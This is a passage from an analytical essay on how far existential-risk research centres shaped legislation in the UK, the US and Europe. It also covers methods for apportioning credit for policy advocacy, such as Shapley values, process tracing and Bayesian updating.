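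In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. Sponsored by Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, it uses the centres' vocabulary much more explicitly than the AI Act does. It defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The definition of existential risk is narrower than the centres' own because it covers only extinction.

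The law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. They had a year to report to Congress and must repeat the assessment every ten years. The law then calls for an annex to federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, after a catastrophe. Officials must test the strategy in an exercise and send Congress recommendations.

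The department gave the research to RAND, a large American policy institute, which published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. RAND (2024) describes the subject in the law's terms, as harm to civilisation on a global scale or even human extinction. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), the RAND newsletter that announced the assessment, lists six threats and hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

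This is close to what the centres' allies had wanted in London. American officials must now by law look twice as far ahead as the House of Lords committee had asked, and their assessment includes supervolcanoes.

Yet no centre has a documented part in the law comparable with FLI's in Brussels. FLI readily publicises its work on legislation, but the policy chapter of its annual report for 2024, the year the assessment came out, mentions neither the law nor the assessment. People close to the centres may have advised Senate staff privately. The definitions suggest that the centres' ideas had reached Congress, but the public evidence does not show that a centre got the bill passed. COVID-19 is again an obvious alternative explanation for the timing.

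The assessment is also the easiest of the duties to fulfil, because an agency can pay someone else to write it. The annex and the exercise would change what officials do after a disaster, but a published assessment isn't evidence that either exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, written about a similarly named bill still before Congress, had already urged people to think about the steps after an assessment. The law's practical effect remains unproven until the agencies can point to a strategy they have tested.

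### California and New York

FLI's American policy work in 2024 centred on a Californian bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and its official sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and the youth group Encode. FLI supported it. The bill covered models that were very expensive to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in dangerous settings.

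Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also introduced by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble the Californian law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
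| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

FLI's priority bill would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The laws that passed mostly punish developers for failing to publish their plans, breaking them or hiding an accident. Several large companies had already written such plans voluntarily, which helps explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and why Newsom could sign it.

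SB 53 still imposes substantive requirements. It bars large developers from quietly abandoning their published safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. Twenty years ago, that scenario would have seemed a topic for an academic seminar at FHI.

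After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Future of Life Institute wrote that it was "only a matter of time before similar efforts succeed", which proved correct if SB 53 counts as similar. FLI also credited its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with an "instrumental role" in supporting legislative efforts such as SB 1047, which is an odd achievement to claim because that bill failed. FLI can reasonably say that it contributed indirectly to SB 53, because it helped build support for SB 1047, whose defeat led Newsom to convene the experts whose report informed the later bill. Encode was again an official sponsor of SB 53, alongside the Secure AI Project and an economic campaign group. States have continued to legislate, and FLI's June 2026 newsletter reported that Illinois had passed what it called "America's strongest AI safety bill".

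### Frontier AI bills in Congress

Federal law has moved more slowly. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, described efforts by IBM and its allies to convince members of Congress that fears about advanced models were exaggerated. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, had talked with the lobbyists for months. He called licences for the most advanced AI "the wrong path" and said that colleagues increasingly agreed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was more open to the concern, but general warnings about frontier models no longer satisfied him, and he wanted to know exactly which harm he would be legislating against.

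In early December 2026, none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI was law. According to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, much the same idea Obernolte had rejected. The others are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

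The list accompanying FLI's 2023 pause letter included a dedicated regulator and liability for harm, so these proposals are closer to what FLI wanted than any American law in force. For now, they are evidence of influence on the policy agenda rather than on enacted law.

### The bills for future generations

The APPG for Future Generations campaigned for a more general law, meant to make every public body consider people not yet born. John Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine and a member of the House of Lords, introduced a private member's bill, the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which followed a Welsh law of 2015. Bird's bill would have created a UK-wide commissioner for future generations and a joint committee of both Houses, and required public bodies to report on what they had done. Private members' bills rarely pass unless the government gives them time. Bird introduced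 his more than once, but it never became law.

Scotland seemed more promising. The Scottish Government announced plans for a Future Generations Commissioner in May 2021, and the APPG listed this among its main achievements. A public consultation in 2023 on a Wellbeing and Sustainable Development Bill found support for a duty on public bodies to think long-term, but respondents were divided about whether a commissioner was needed. The government also proposed to make the wellbeing of people "now and in the future" a central purpose of its National Performance Framework, the goals it uses to judge its own work. This would encourage officials to think further ahead but would not legally oblige them to.

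Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, then introduced the bill. Hilton, writing as weeatquince in December 2025, thought it unlikely to pass before the 2026 election, and unfinished bills fall when the Scottish Parliament dissolves. He had lowered his rating of the Scottish result from medium to low. He also wrote that the APPG's work as a whole could have had more impact with more specific requests. The Scottish consultation is a fair example, since people readily agreed with the principle but were less sure about an actual office.

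### A treaty on autonomous weapons

FLI's oldest legal campaign is against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In 2015 it published an open letter, which the AI researcher Toby Walsh released, warning against an arms race in AI. Over 20,000 people had signed it by August 2017, including more than 3,100 AI and robotics researchers, according to the Future of Life Institute (2017). In a 2018 pledge, more than 2,400 people promised never to help build such weapons and asked governments for laws against them, Fortune (2018) reported.

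Human rights groups were already working for a ban when FLI was founded in 2014. They had started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the year before, and the International Committee of the Red Cross later called for binding rules too. FLI contributed money and scientists' signatures, and increasingly took part in the diplomacy. In April 2024 it attended a conference in Sierra Leone, where West African states agreed to support a treaty, and another in Vienna with representatives from 144 states. It also wrote a guide to the subject for diplomats.

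States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. FLI's 2024 report praised the Vienna conference for moving beyond this "limited framework". By 2026, however, FLI was co-sponsoring a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others. Ministers and UN officials there asked states to open treaty negotiations at the convention's own review conference in November, according to a list of related projects on FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* page. In February 2026 FLI had also published a statement by Tegmark calling for a US prohibition on fully autonomous weapons and a global ban (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

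The November conference could at most start negotiations. States would then have to agree on a text and ratify it. In December 2026, eleven years after FLI's first letter, no treaty banning these weapons was in force.

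## How to tell whether a centre made the difference

Several organisations worked for almost every change described so far, and a pandemic or a new chatbot also helped bring many of them about. Judging how much credit one organisation deserves means asking both how much of the work it did and what would have happened without it. A group can do most of the work for a change that was coming anyway, or make a small contribution that nobody else would have made.

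An organisation's attribution share is its percentage of all the outside work behind a change, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100%. Its counterfactual impact is the probability that the change would not have happened without it, and these probabilities need not add up to 100%. Sam Hilton used both measures to score the APPG for Future Generations.

The word "outside" excludes ministers and officials. A group with a 50% attribution share did half of the outside lobbying, research and organising, but that work may be a small part of why the government acted. A pandemic isn't part of that work, so it never lowers a group's attribution share. It can greatly lower the group's counterfactual impact, though, because it might have been enough to bring about the change on its own.

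### Ten necessary groups, two interchangeable ones

In his 2025 review of the APPG's work, Hilton, writing as weeatquince, gives the example of a change that took ten necessary steps, each by a different organisation. Every organisation can claim a counterfactual impact of 100%, but if they all did the same amount of work, each has an attribution share of only 10%.

Suppose that two think tanks send a minister the same proposal, and either one would have persuaded her. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the change would have happened without it. But the change would not have happened without at least one of them. The ten organisations' figures add up to 1,000% and the two think tanks' figures add up to zero, although each campaign produced one change.

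*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends these figures but argues that adding them together is a mistake. Each figure compares the real world with an imagined world in which a single group is missing. To learn what ten groups achieved together, one has to imagine all ten missing at once. The essay also warns that the comparison must account for how the remaining groups would react. If CSER had declined to give evidence to a committee, FHI might have sent somebody in its place, and a calculation that ignored this would overstate CSER's impact.

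Game theorists divide the credit another way, using the Shapley value. A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins the campaign, taken over every order in which the groups could join. If a campaign needs all ten of its groups, only the last to join turns failure into success. Each group is last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 10% of the credit. If either of two groups could succeed alone, the first to join achieves everything. Each is first in half the orders, so each gets 50%. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives Newton and Leibniz as an example of this second case, since either would have invented calculus without the other.

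Real campaigns usually mix the two cases. Suppose a change needs a willing minister and a proposal from either of two centres. The three can join in six different orders. The minister supplies the last thing needed in four of them, and each centre does so in one.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, all necessary | 100% each | 10% each |
| Two groups, either sufficient | 0% each | 50% each |
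| A willing minister and either of two centres | Minister 100%, each centre 0% | Minister 67%, each centre 17% |

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, a participant who adds nothing gets nothing, and credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each. But the calculation gives equal weight to every order in which participants might join, including orders that could never have happened. In one of Sempere's examples, a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity then reminds people to use them. The two share the credit for the extra vaccinations equally, and would do so even if the charity had come first. That seems fair if both wanted people vaccinated, but less so if the government built the clinics to win votes and didn't care whether people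 used them.

The rule also requires knowing what would have happened with every possible combination of groups. Ten groups form 1,024 combinations, and historians of a policy could rarely establish the outcome for even two or three.

Worse, the answer depends on how one counts the participants. Sempere's charity causes 500,000 extra vaccinations and gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one participant. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, although nobody has behaved differently. This is a serious problem for the centres, which share staff, founders and funders. If the two think tanks that wrote to the minister depended on the same donor and would have closed together, they count as one participant, and their counterfactual impact rises from zero to 100%.

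Sempere prefers Shapley values because he thinks counterfactual figures mislead donors. Two donors with $1,000 each could jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor can claim all 15 units from the joint project, so both choose it, and the total benefit is 15 units instead of 20. In the discussion below *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a defender of counterfactuals replied that donors who thought properly about their options would coordinate. The same person gave a counterexample in which a $2 contribution completes a project worth $1 billion. A donor who counted only a billionth of the benefit, or $1, would keep the $2, and the project would fail.

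That example is persuasive for somebody deciding what to do next. Shapley values seem better for dividing credit after a campaign has finished, especially when several groups cite the same success in applications to the same funder.

### What the APPG's scores show

Unusually, the APPG's secretariat published its scores and then revised them. In 2021 Brian and Hilton scored the government's promised review of risk assessment. In 2025 Hilton scored the review and the House of Lords committee on risk planning together; the APPG had also counted the committee as a success.

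| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** (with the Lords committee in 2025) | | |
| Size of impact | High | Medium |
| Attribution share | 85% | 50% |
| Counterfactual impact | 67% | 67% |
| **Scottish plans for a Future Generations Commissioner** | | |
| Size of impact | Medium | Low |
| Attribution share | 95% | 45% |
| Counterfactual impact | 95% | 95% |

The attribution shares fell because other organisations kept working. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for instance, pressed the government to adopt the Lords committee's recommendations. The APPG did no less work than in 2021, but the total across all organisations had grown.

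The 67% for the risk review comes from the secretariat's staff, who put the chance of a review happening anyway at about a third. Before writing their paper on the subject, they would have put it at less than 10%, but they raised the estimate because they had succeeded so easily. Brian and Hilton advise other campaigners to push on "doors that will open if pushed", and add that there is no benefit in pushing for things that will happen anyway. However, campaigners will find it hard to tell these cases apart, because success comes easily in both.

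The Scottish figure of 95% deserves more doubt. Hilton carried it over from 2021 without a new estimate. If it covers only the announcement of May 2021, other groups' later work can't have reduced the APPG's share. If it also covers what followed, that work counts, and the figure depends on whether Scotland would have debated a similar bill by 2025 without the APPG. Scottish charities were already campaigning on sustainable development, and Brian and Hilton thought those charities' preferences explained why the promised bill's title left out "future generations". It seems a good deal more than 5% likely that Scotland would have had a bill on wellbeing and sustainable development without any help from the APPG.

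The APPG's share also depends on who counts as part of the APPG. Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP and one of the group's vice-chairs, became interested after one of its events. The secretariat introduced her to the Welsh commissioner and helped draft a resolution, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. Brian and Hilton credited the APPG, "especially" Whitford. If she and the secretariat were separate participants and both were necessary, neither could have a Shapley value above 50%.

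Brian and Hilton's boldest figure was a cost of roughly £35,000 per policy win. The APPG for Future Generations reported costs of about £38,000 for the fifteen months to May 2020, and Brian and Hilton reported £63,500 for the next thirteen. The total of £101,500 for three successes roughly matches their figure, but the cost per win rises quickly if successes are counted more strictly.

| What counts as a win | Wins | Cost of each |
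|---|---|---|
| The Lords committee, the risk review and the Scottish plans | 3 | £34,000 |
| The committee and the review together, and the Scottish plans | 2 | £51,000 |
| The same two, weighted by counterfactual impact | 1.62 | £63,000 |
| Only the committee and review, weighted by counterfactual impact | 0.67 | £151,000 |

Even £151,000 omits some costs. The secretariat estimated that its first period would have cost about £80,000 at the salaries its staff could have earned elsewhere, which would raise that figure to £214,000. None of these sums includes the other organisations' follow-up work, which is also part of what the changes cost. Brian and Hilton warned that later years might bring a regression to the mean. weeatquince lists no new British success after 2021, only a parliamentary group on foresight in Ukraine, so adding the later years' costs would raise the price again.

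Still, £214,000 is very little for improving how a government assesses disasters, if the improvement is real. The main uncertainty is how much the wins were worth, and dividing the cost by the number of wins doesn't measure that.

### No second Britain

Medical researchers can give some patients a drug and others a placebo, but nobody can rerun 2020 in a Britain without CSER. In *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), an interview published by the London environment and development institute IIED, the evaluation researcher Barbara Befani explains that evaluators of policy influence can hardly ever find a control case that is the same as theirs except for the absence of the campaigners.

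Other countries are poor stand-ins for a world without the centres. Canada has no equivalent of FHI, but its government's foresight unit cites Ord and Bostrom, so the centres have influenced it too. Comparisons like the one with the G7's work under Japan's presidency can show that governments would have discussed AI anyway, but they are much weaker evidence of what those governments would have discussed without two decades of books and papers from Oxford and Cambridge.

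Comparing the same country before and after can also mislead. The APPG for Future Generations tracked how often parliamentarians said "future generations" relative to how often they said "and", to adjust for the total amount of debate. Use of the phrase rose to about two and a half times its level when the group began. But the group was helping to promote a Future Generations Bill, and debates on the bill used its title. Tracking a similar phrase that nobody was promoting, such as "the long term", would at least have shown whether Parliament was becoming more interested in the future in general.

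The British government's evaluation guidance, *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* (updated in 2025), describes a more systematic method, qualitative comparative analysis. Researchers take a set of cases, ideally between ten and fifty, and record whether each had certain features. For the centres, these might be a recent crisis, a sympathetic minister, organised opposition from companies, and a detailed proposal from a centre. The researchers then look for combinations of features associated with success. If campaigns with a crisis succeeded equally often with and without a centre's proposal, that would be evidence against the centres having made a difference. The results would depend heavily on who chose the cases, because campaigners tend to remember their successes and forget attempts that got no response.

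### Tracing the process

When there is no comparison group, evaluators can use process tracing, which examines a single case closely. They set out how a centre might have caused a change, list the rival explanations, and look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

Some evidence works as a hoop test, which a true explanation has to pass. Failing the test almost rules an explanation out, but passing it proves little. For example, a cause must come before its effect. The British government announced its AI taskforce nine days before FLI's pause letter, so the letter can't explain why the taskforce was set up. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, mentions the APPG's paper on risk management and says the government "has since committed publicly" to a review. This shows that the paper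 came before the commitment, but it also came before everything else the government did that year.

In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly. The Scottish campaign has something close to a smoking gun. Brian and Hilton report that the governing party's manifesto changed the title of Whitford's proposed bill but kept the content of her resolution, which the secretariat had helped to draft. Evidence too weak to strongly support or undermine an explanation is called a "straw in the wind", and most meetings and friendly emails are evidence of this kind.

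Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, recommend combining these tests with contribution analysis. An evaluator starts with a theory of change, which is a step-by-step account of how the work should have led to the result. The evaluator gathers existing evidence for each step, looks for the weakest links, collects new evidence about those, and revises the account. Befani and Mayne set four conditions for concluding that the work contributed:

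- The theory was plausible to begin with.
- The organisation did what the theory says it did.
- The expected steps happened, and the assumptions behind them held.
- The evaluator has accounted for the other influences.

The APPG's risk paper does well on the first three conditions, because senior civil servants attended its launch, and officials promised a review and thanked Hilton. The claim that it made the difference is weak only on the last condition, because of COVID-19.

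Contribution analysis identifies a package of causes that was enough to produce the change, then tests whether the organisation was an essential part of it. Both of the interchangeable think tanks can therefore get credit if the minister read both proposals, even though neither was strictly needed. The method does not measure how large each contribution was. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges that process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate a programme's net effect.

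### Putting numbers on the evidence

Evaluators sometimes make these judgements explicit with Bayes' theorem, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change one's confidence. Suppose that a researcher starts with a 30% probability, called the prior, that a centre influenced a passage in a government strategy. The researcher then finds the centre's distinctive wording in the passage. If the centre did influence it, the probability of finding such wording might be 0.6, since officials often rewrite what they borrow. If the centre did not, the probability might be 0.1, to allow for coincidence. The new probability is:

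(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%

Now suppose the researcher finds only that the centre met the officials who wrote the strategy. The probability of a meeting is high if the centre had influence, say 0.9, but it is also high if the centre had none, say 0.7, because officials meet plenty of people whose advice they ignore. The same calculation gives 0.27 ÷ 0.76, or about 36%. It would take roughly seven such meetings to provide as much evidence as one copied phrase, and only if the meetings were independent evidence. Repeated meetings with the same officials are not.

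The APPG's secretariat met with the UN in June 2021, three months before the publication of *Our Common Agenda*, which included several proposals the secretariat liked. Brian and Hilton of the secretariat described their role as "negligible" and thought the proposals would have appeared without them.

Missing evidence also lowers the estimate. If the researcher searches for copied wording and finds none, the 30% falls to 16%. Learning that no meeting took place would cut it to about 13%. Much as in a hoop test, a meeting is almost no proof of influence, but the lack of one counts against it.

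The result depends on the estimates. With a prior of 10%, the copied wording raises the probability only to 40%, and with a prior of 50% it raises it to 86%. The 0.1 probability of such a match without the centre's influence is even easier to get wrong. For example, FLI's definition of general-purpose AI resembled the AI Act's, but FLI had assembled it from texts already in circulation. If the 0.1 were 0.5, the shared wording would raise a prior of 30% only to 34%.

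Befani and Mayne use the same reasoning to explain why praise from people with a stake in a project is weak evidence, since they would probably praise it whether or not it had worked. If a centre's staff had a 95% chance of claiming influence when they had it and a 90% chance when they didn't, their claim would raise the probability that they had it from 30% to 31%.

Even if the 72% is convincing, it is only the probability that the centre influenced the passage at all. If there were also a 50% chance that officials would have written something equivalent without that influence, the probability of counterfactual impact would be 36%.

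Evaluators who use this method report their confidence in each step. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies a version called contribution tracing to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Evaluators and the people involved agree beforehand on what would prove or disprove the claim, and "critical friends" then argue for the rival explanations. Any centre can do this without permission. The arguments over the AI Act would be clearer if FLI had listed in 2022 which clauses it expected to appear without its help.

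### Changes that only came sooner

Counterfactual impact is a single probability, but its value depends on the date chosen, because many campaigns bring forward a change that would have come eventually. Suppose a centre persuades a government to adopt a rule in 2023 that it would otherwise have adopted in 2026. The centre's counterfactual impact is 100% if we measure whether the rule exists by 2024, but zero if we measure whether it exists by 2030.

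The value of the change comes from the three extra years the rule is in force. If the rule halves the annual chance of some catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, bringing it forward by three years prevents about 0.15 percentage points of risk. A rule that lasted thirty years and would never have existed without the centre would prevent about ten times as much. Three years could still matter a great deal if they included the most dangerous ones, as people who worry about fast progress in AI tend to expect.

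An evaluation in Uganda reached this kind of conclusion. A network of conservation and anti-poverty groups wanted people near a national park to receive more of the fee tourists pay to see mountain gorillas. According to IIED's *Influencing policy change in Uganda*, the network "appeared to have accelerated and shaped" the wildlife authority's decision to pay local people more. They were already pressing for this because the authority had just raised the fee. One member of the network also belonged to the authority, and the network's research linked illegal activity in the park to resentment about the money. Befani told IIED that confidence in some parts of the claim stayed fairly low because the evaluators couldn't speak to people who might have given stronger evidence.

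It is reasonable to say that the centres' people accelerated and shaped Britain's five-year risk horizon, which already had powerful supporters inside government. That is a respectable achievement, but the usual scores don't reflect it well.

### Whether advocacy can be measured

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) argues that the methods used to evaluate food banks or job training are almost useless for political work. It compares two American campaigns, one for health-care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years and large sums, built broad coalitions and prepared detailed policies. In 2010 Congress passed the health-care bill, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck.

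Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. Telephoning Congress in large numbers was effective until everybody did it. Early progress can also backfire, because a small law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or may alert opponents. A centre that wins a weak law might therefore leave things worse than if it had done nothing, even though the law would count as a success in a tally of laws passed.

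Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to spread their money over many bets and judge the whole collection, rather than single projects, over the longest practical period. They thought funders should look hardest at whether organisations adapt, attract good people and have the trust of others in their field. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who pieces together a picture from biased and incomplete sources.

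Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds school reform in the United States, disagreed in a reply in the same magazine. They described grants to a group that published a report on teacher quality. The foundation had come to set measures in advance, including media coverage and downloads. When the US education secretary cited the report in a speech, they took this as "clear and objective evidence" that the group was having an impact. But a citation can change little, as Boris Johnson's use of Ord shows. The foundation's staff also asked grantees to state beforehand who would do what, by when, by how much, and how anyone would know. This is a sounder test, because a written prediction is hard to adjust after a lucky win.

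The APPG had set itself such targets, and met 59% of them in 2020–21. Most covered things such as membership, attendance and publications, so they measured whether the secretariat had done what it planned. Only two concerned changes in policy. The secretariat counted both as met, citing a Scottish promise for one and a promised review for the other.

Other replies were less hostile. A group of professional evaluators wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Teles and Schmitt were right about the difficulty, but that evaluation had more to offer than randomised trials. The Review's *Assessing advocacy* proposed rating a campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to support a funder's judgement. Such ratings could help in choosing which campaign to fund, but they would not show which group deserved credit for a law that several had worked on.

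Teles and Schmitt had mostly wanted to protect campaigners from bad metrics. In *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles said he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates prepare the bullet and chance mostly decides when it fires. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows, and suggests that a centre with a good proposal and no window may deserve more credit than one that happened to be present when a decision was made.

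They are right to distrust precise scores, and the difference between 67% and 60% for the APPG means nothing. But their scepticism goes too far if it discourages people from checking dates, drafts and rival explanations, because these checks can sometimes rule out a claim. Judging organisations by reputation is also riskier with the centres than with most campaigners. Teles and Schmitt admit that people with close personal links rate each other too generously, and many of the people best placed to assess CSER or FLI have worked for, funded or received money from one of them.

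Looking back after a long time works better. weeatquince recommends that policy groups review their successes after five and ten years. The APPG claimed credit for 95% of the work behind a medium-sized success until Hilton went back to Scotland's plans, which have so far produced no commissioner.

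## How the centres claim credit

The APPG's secretariat later lowered its own scores. Universities rarely do that, and the most detailed claims about FHI's and CSER's influence come from documents that Oxford and Cambridge wrote to win public money.

In 2014 and again in 2021, Britain's higher-education funding bodies graded university research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Part of each department's result came from impact case studies, in which universities described what their research had changed outside academia. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for CSER's researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, quotes the official definition of impact as "any effect on, change or benefit to" the economy, society, public policy and much else.

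Panels of academics and research users grade each case study from unclassified to four stars, according to how far the effect reached and how much it mattered. Impact made up 20% of a department's result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. The results help set block grants worth about £2 billion a year in England. Four-star work there earns four times as much as three-star work, and anything lower earns nothing. The funding bodies don't publish scores for individual case studies, so outsiders can't tell how the panels graded those about FHI and CSER.

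The 2021 form allowed about 750 words on the impact and about ten supporting sources. The university chooses the sources, which often include letters from people it has worked with. The form has no questions about rival explanations or failed attempts. The impact has to come from the university's own research, but several universities can claim the same impact if each made a distinct contribution.

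### From interviews to recommendations

Oxford's case study on FHI for the 2014 exercise, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, mostly lists invitations. It records that Bostrom advised the consultancy Booz Allen, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, the insurer Amlin and a forum run by the US State Department. He also helped to prepare talking points for a meeting between the investor Yuri Milner and the leaders of the G8. The case study then lists eight public talks and more than twenty media outlets.

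Oxford concluded that all this had a "large impact on policy", but it named no law, budget or official procedure that had changed. Its closest example was a Royal Society report, from a meeting Bostrom had advised, that reached a US presidential commission on bioethics. Oxford quoted the commission's closing summary with five cuts, leaving only the remark that members had heard a lot about values and "the value of understanding risk". The only letter of support came from an education correspondent at BBC News, and Oxford cited it beside the readership figures for a BBC article, so it was evidence of public attention rather than of influence on policy.

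Oxford also counted the founding of CSER as a result of Bostrom's work. Seven years later, Cambridge counted FLI among the organisations that CSER had influenced. These claims are probably true, but they are evidence of the field's growth rather than of changes in government.

*AI*, the University of Oxford's 2021 case study on FHI, is much easier to check. Under the heading "Changed policy regarding future of AI", it makes three claims about British policy and cites pages or paragraphs for each. All three concern recommendations, two from select committees and one from an all-party parliamentary group, and Oxford doesn't say what the government did about any of them.

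### A commission, PhD places and an international lens

Oxford's first claim is that testimony by FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt "informed" a House of Commons committee's call for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Oxford dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, but this is presumably a mistake, because the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists him on 24 May, in the inquiry's first session.

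Oxford also seems to have credited the wrong evidence. In its October 2016 report, the Science and Technology Committee used Cotton-Barratt's spoken answers for other points, such as Britain's lead in thinking about the implications of AI. For the idea of a commission, it cited written evidence that FHI had submitted jointly with CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. The four organisations wanted something like the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s.

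FHI had therefore asked for something very close to what the committee recommended, which supports the claim better than the evidence Oxford gave. But Future Advocacy, a campaigning think tank, made the same suggestion, and Nesta, an innovation foundation, had published a proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. Nick Jennings, speaking for a Royal Society working group, also recommended Warnock's approach to MPs earlier in the same session. If the three written proposals deserve equal credit, and the four bodies behind FHI's joint proposal split theirs equally, FHI's share is about 8%. This estimate is too crude to rely on, but a reader of the case study would probably have guessed a far higher figure.

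Ministers replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the ministers' "signal" that they would draw on expertise when setting principles for AI. This was much less than a commission, and the Alan Turing Institute, which was supposed to host one, never did.

The closest thing the government created was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that ministers announced in November 2017, never put into law and renamed in 2024. The Royal Society and the British Academy have at least as good a claim to credit for it as FHI. Both academies were already reviewing the governance of data and machine learning when the MPs reported (Royal Society, 2016). A review of the AI industry for the government then cited their findings, according to the Royal Society's *Response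 to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017). CSER's guide lists the advisory body among achievements made through research advice, but doesn't explain what CSER did.

Oxford's second claim is that "following" Bostrom's evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI on 10 October 2017, the committee recommended that funding for PhD places in AI "be further expanded". Oxford does not claim that Bostrom or FHI asked for more places. The committee heard 57 witnesses, and the word "further" shows that an expansion had already begun. Five days after Bostrom appeared, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published their review of the AI industry, which called for at least 200 extra PhD places. They can hardly have got the idea from his testimony. Research funders had taken an interest even earlier. In 2016 Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK told MPs that the existing doctoral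 training centres had about ten applicants for each place.

The government published its reply to the Lords in June 2018. Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called it "broadly supportive", and Computer Weekly reported that ministers pointed to a new industrial master's programme in their response on university education. In 2019 the government announced sixteen centres for doctoral training in AI, with room for about 1,000 students. This is the only one of Oxford's three claims where something clearly happened, but it has the weakest connection to FHI. It would also be an odd success for FHI, since many of those students would presumably go on to make AI more capable.

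The same Lords report also recommended that funders require applicants for AI research grants to show awareness of how their work might be misused. This recommendation, which Oxford put second, was much nearer to FHI's concerns. Nelson had told MPs that the research councils gave researchers guidelines on the effects of their work, so even this was partly existing practice. Still, FHI had published on misuse and could have made a proper case for credit here.

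The third claim rests on a report by the APPG on AI, which, like the APPG for future generations, has no official status. According to the quotation Oxford gives, Allan Dafoe had described AI as both a national and an international issue. The group then recommended applying "both a national and international lens", along with research or a forum to map what other countries were doing. The wording is close enough that Dafoe probably influenced it. But hardly anybody would argue for the opposite, and Oxford names nothing that followed from the recommendation. Britain did join the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, though France and Canada had started it.

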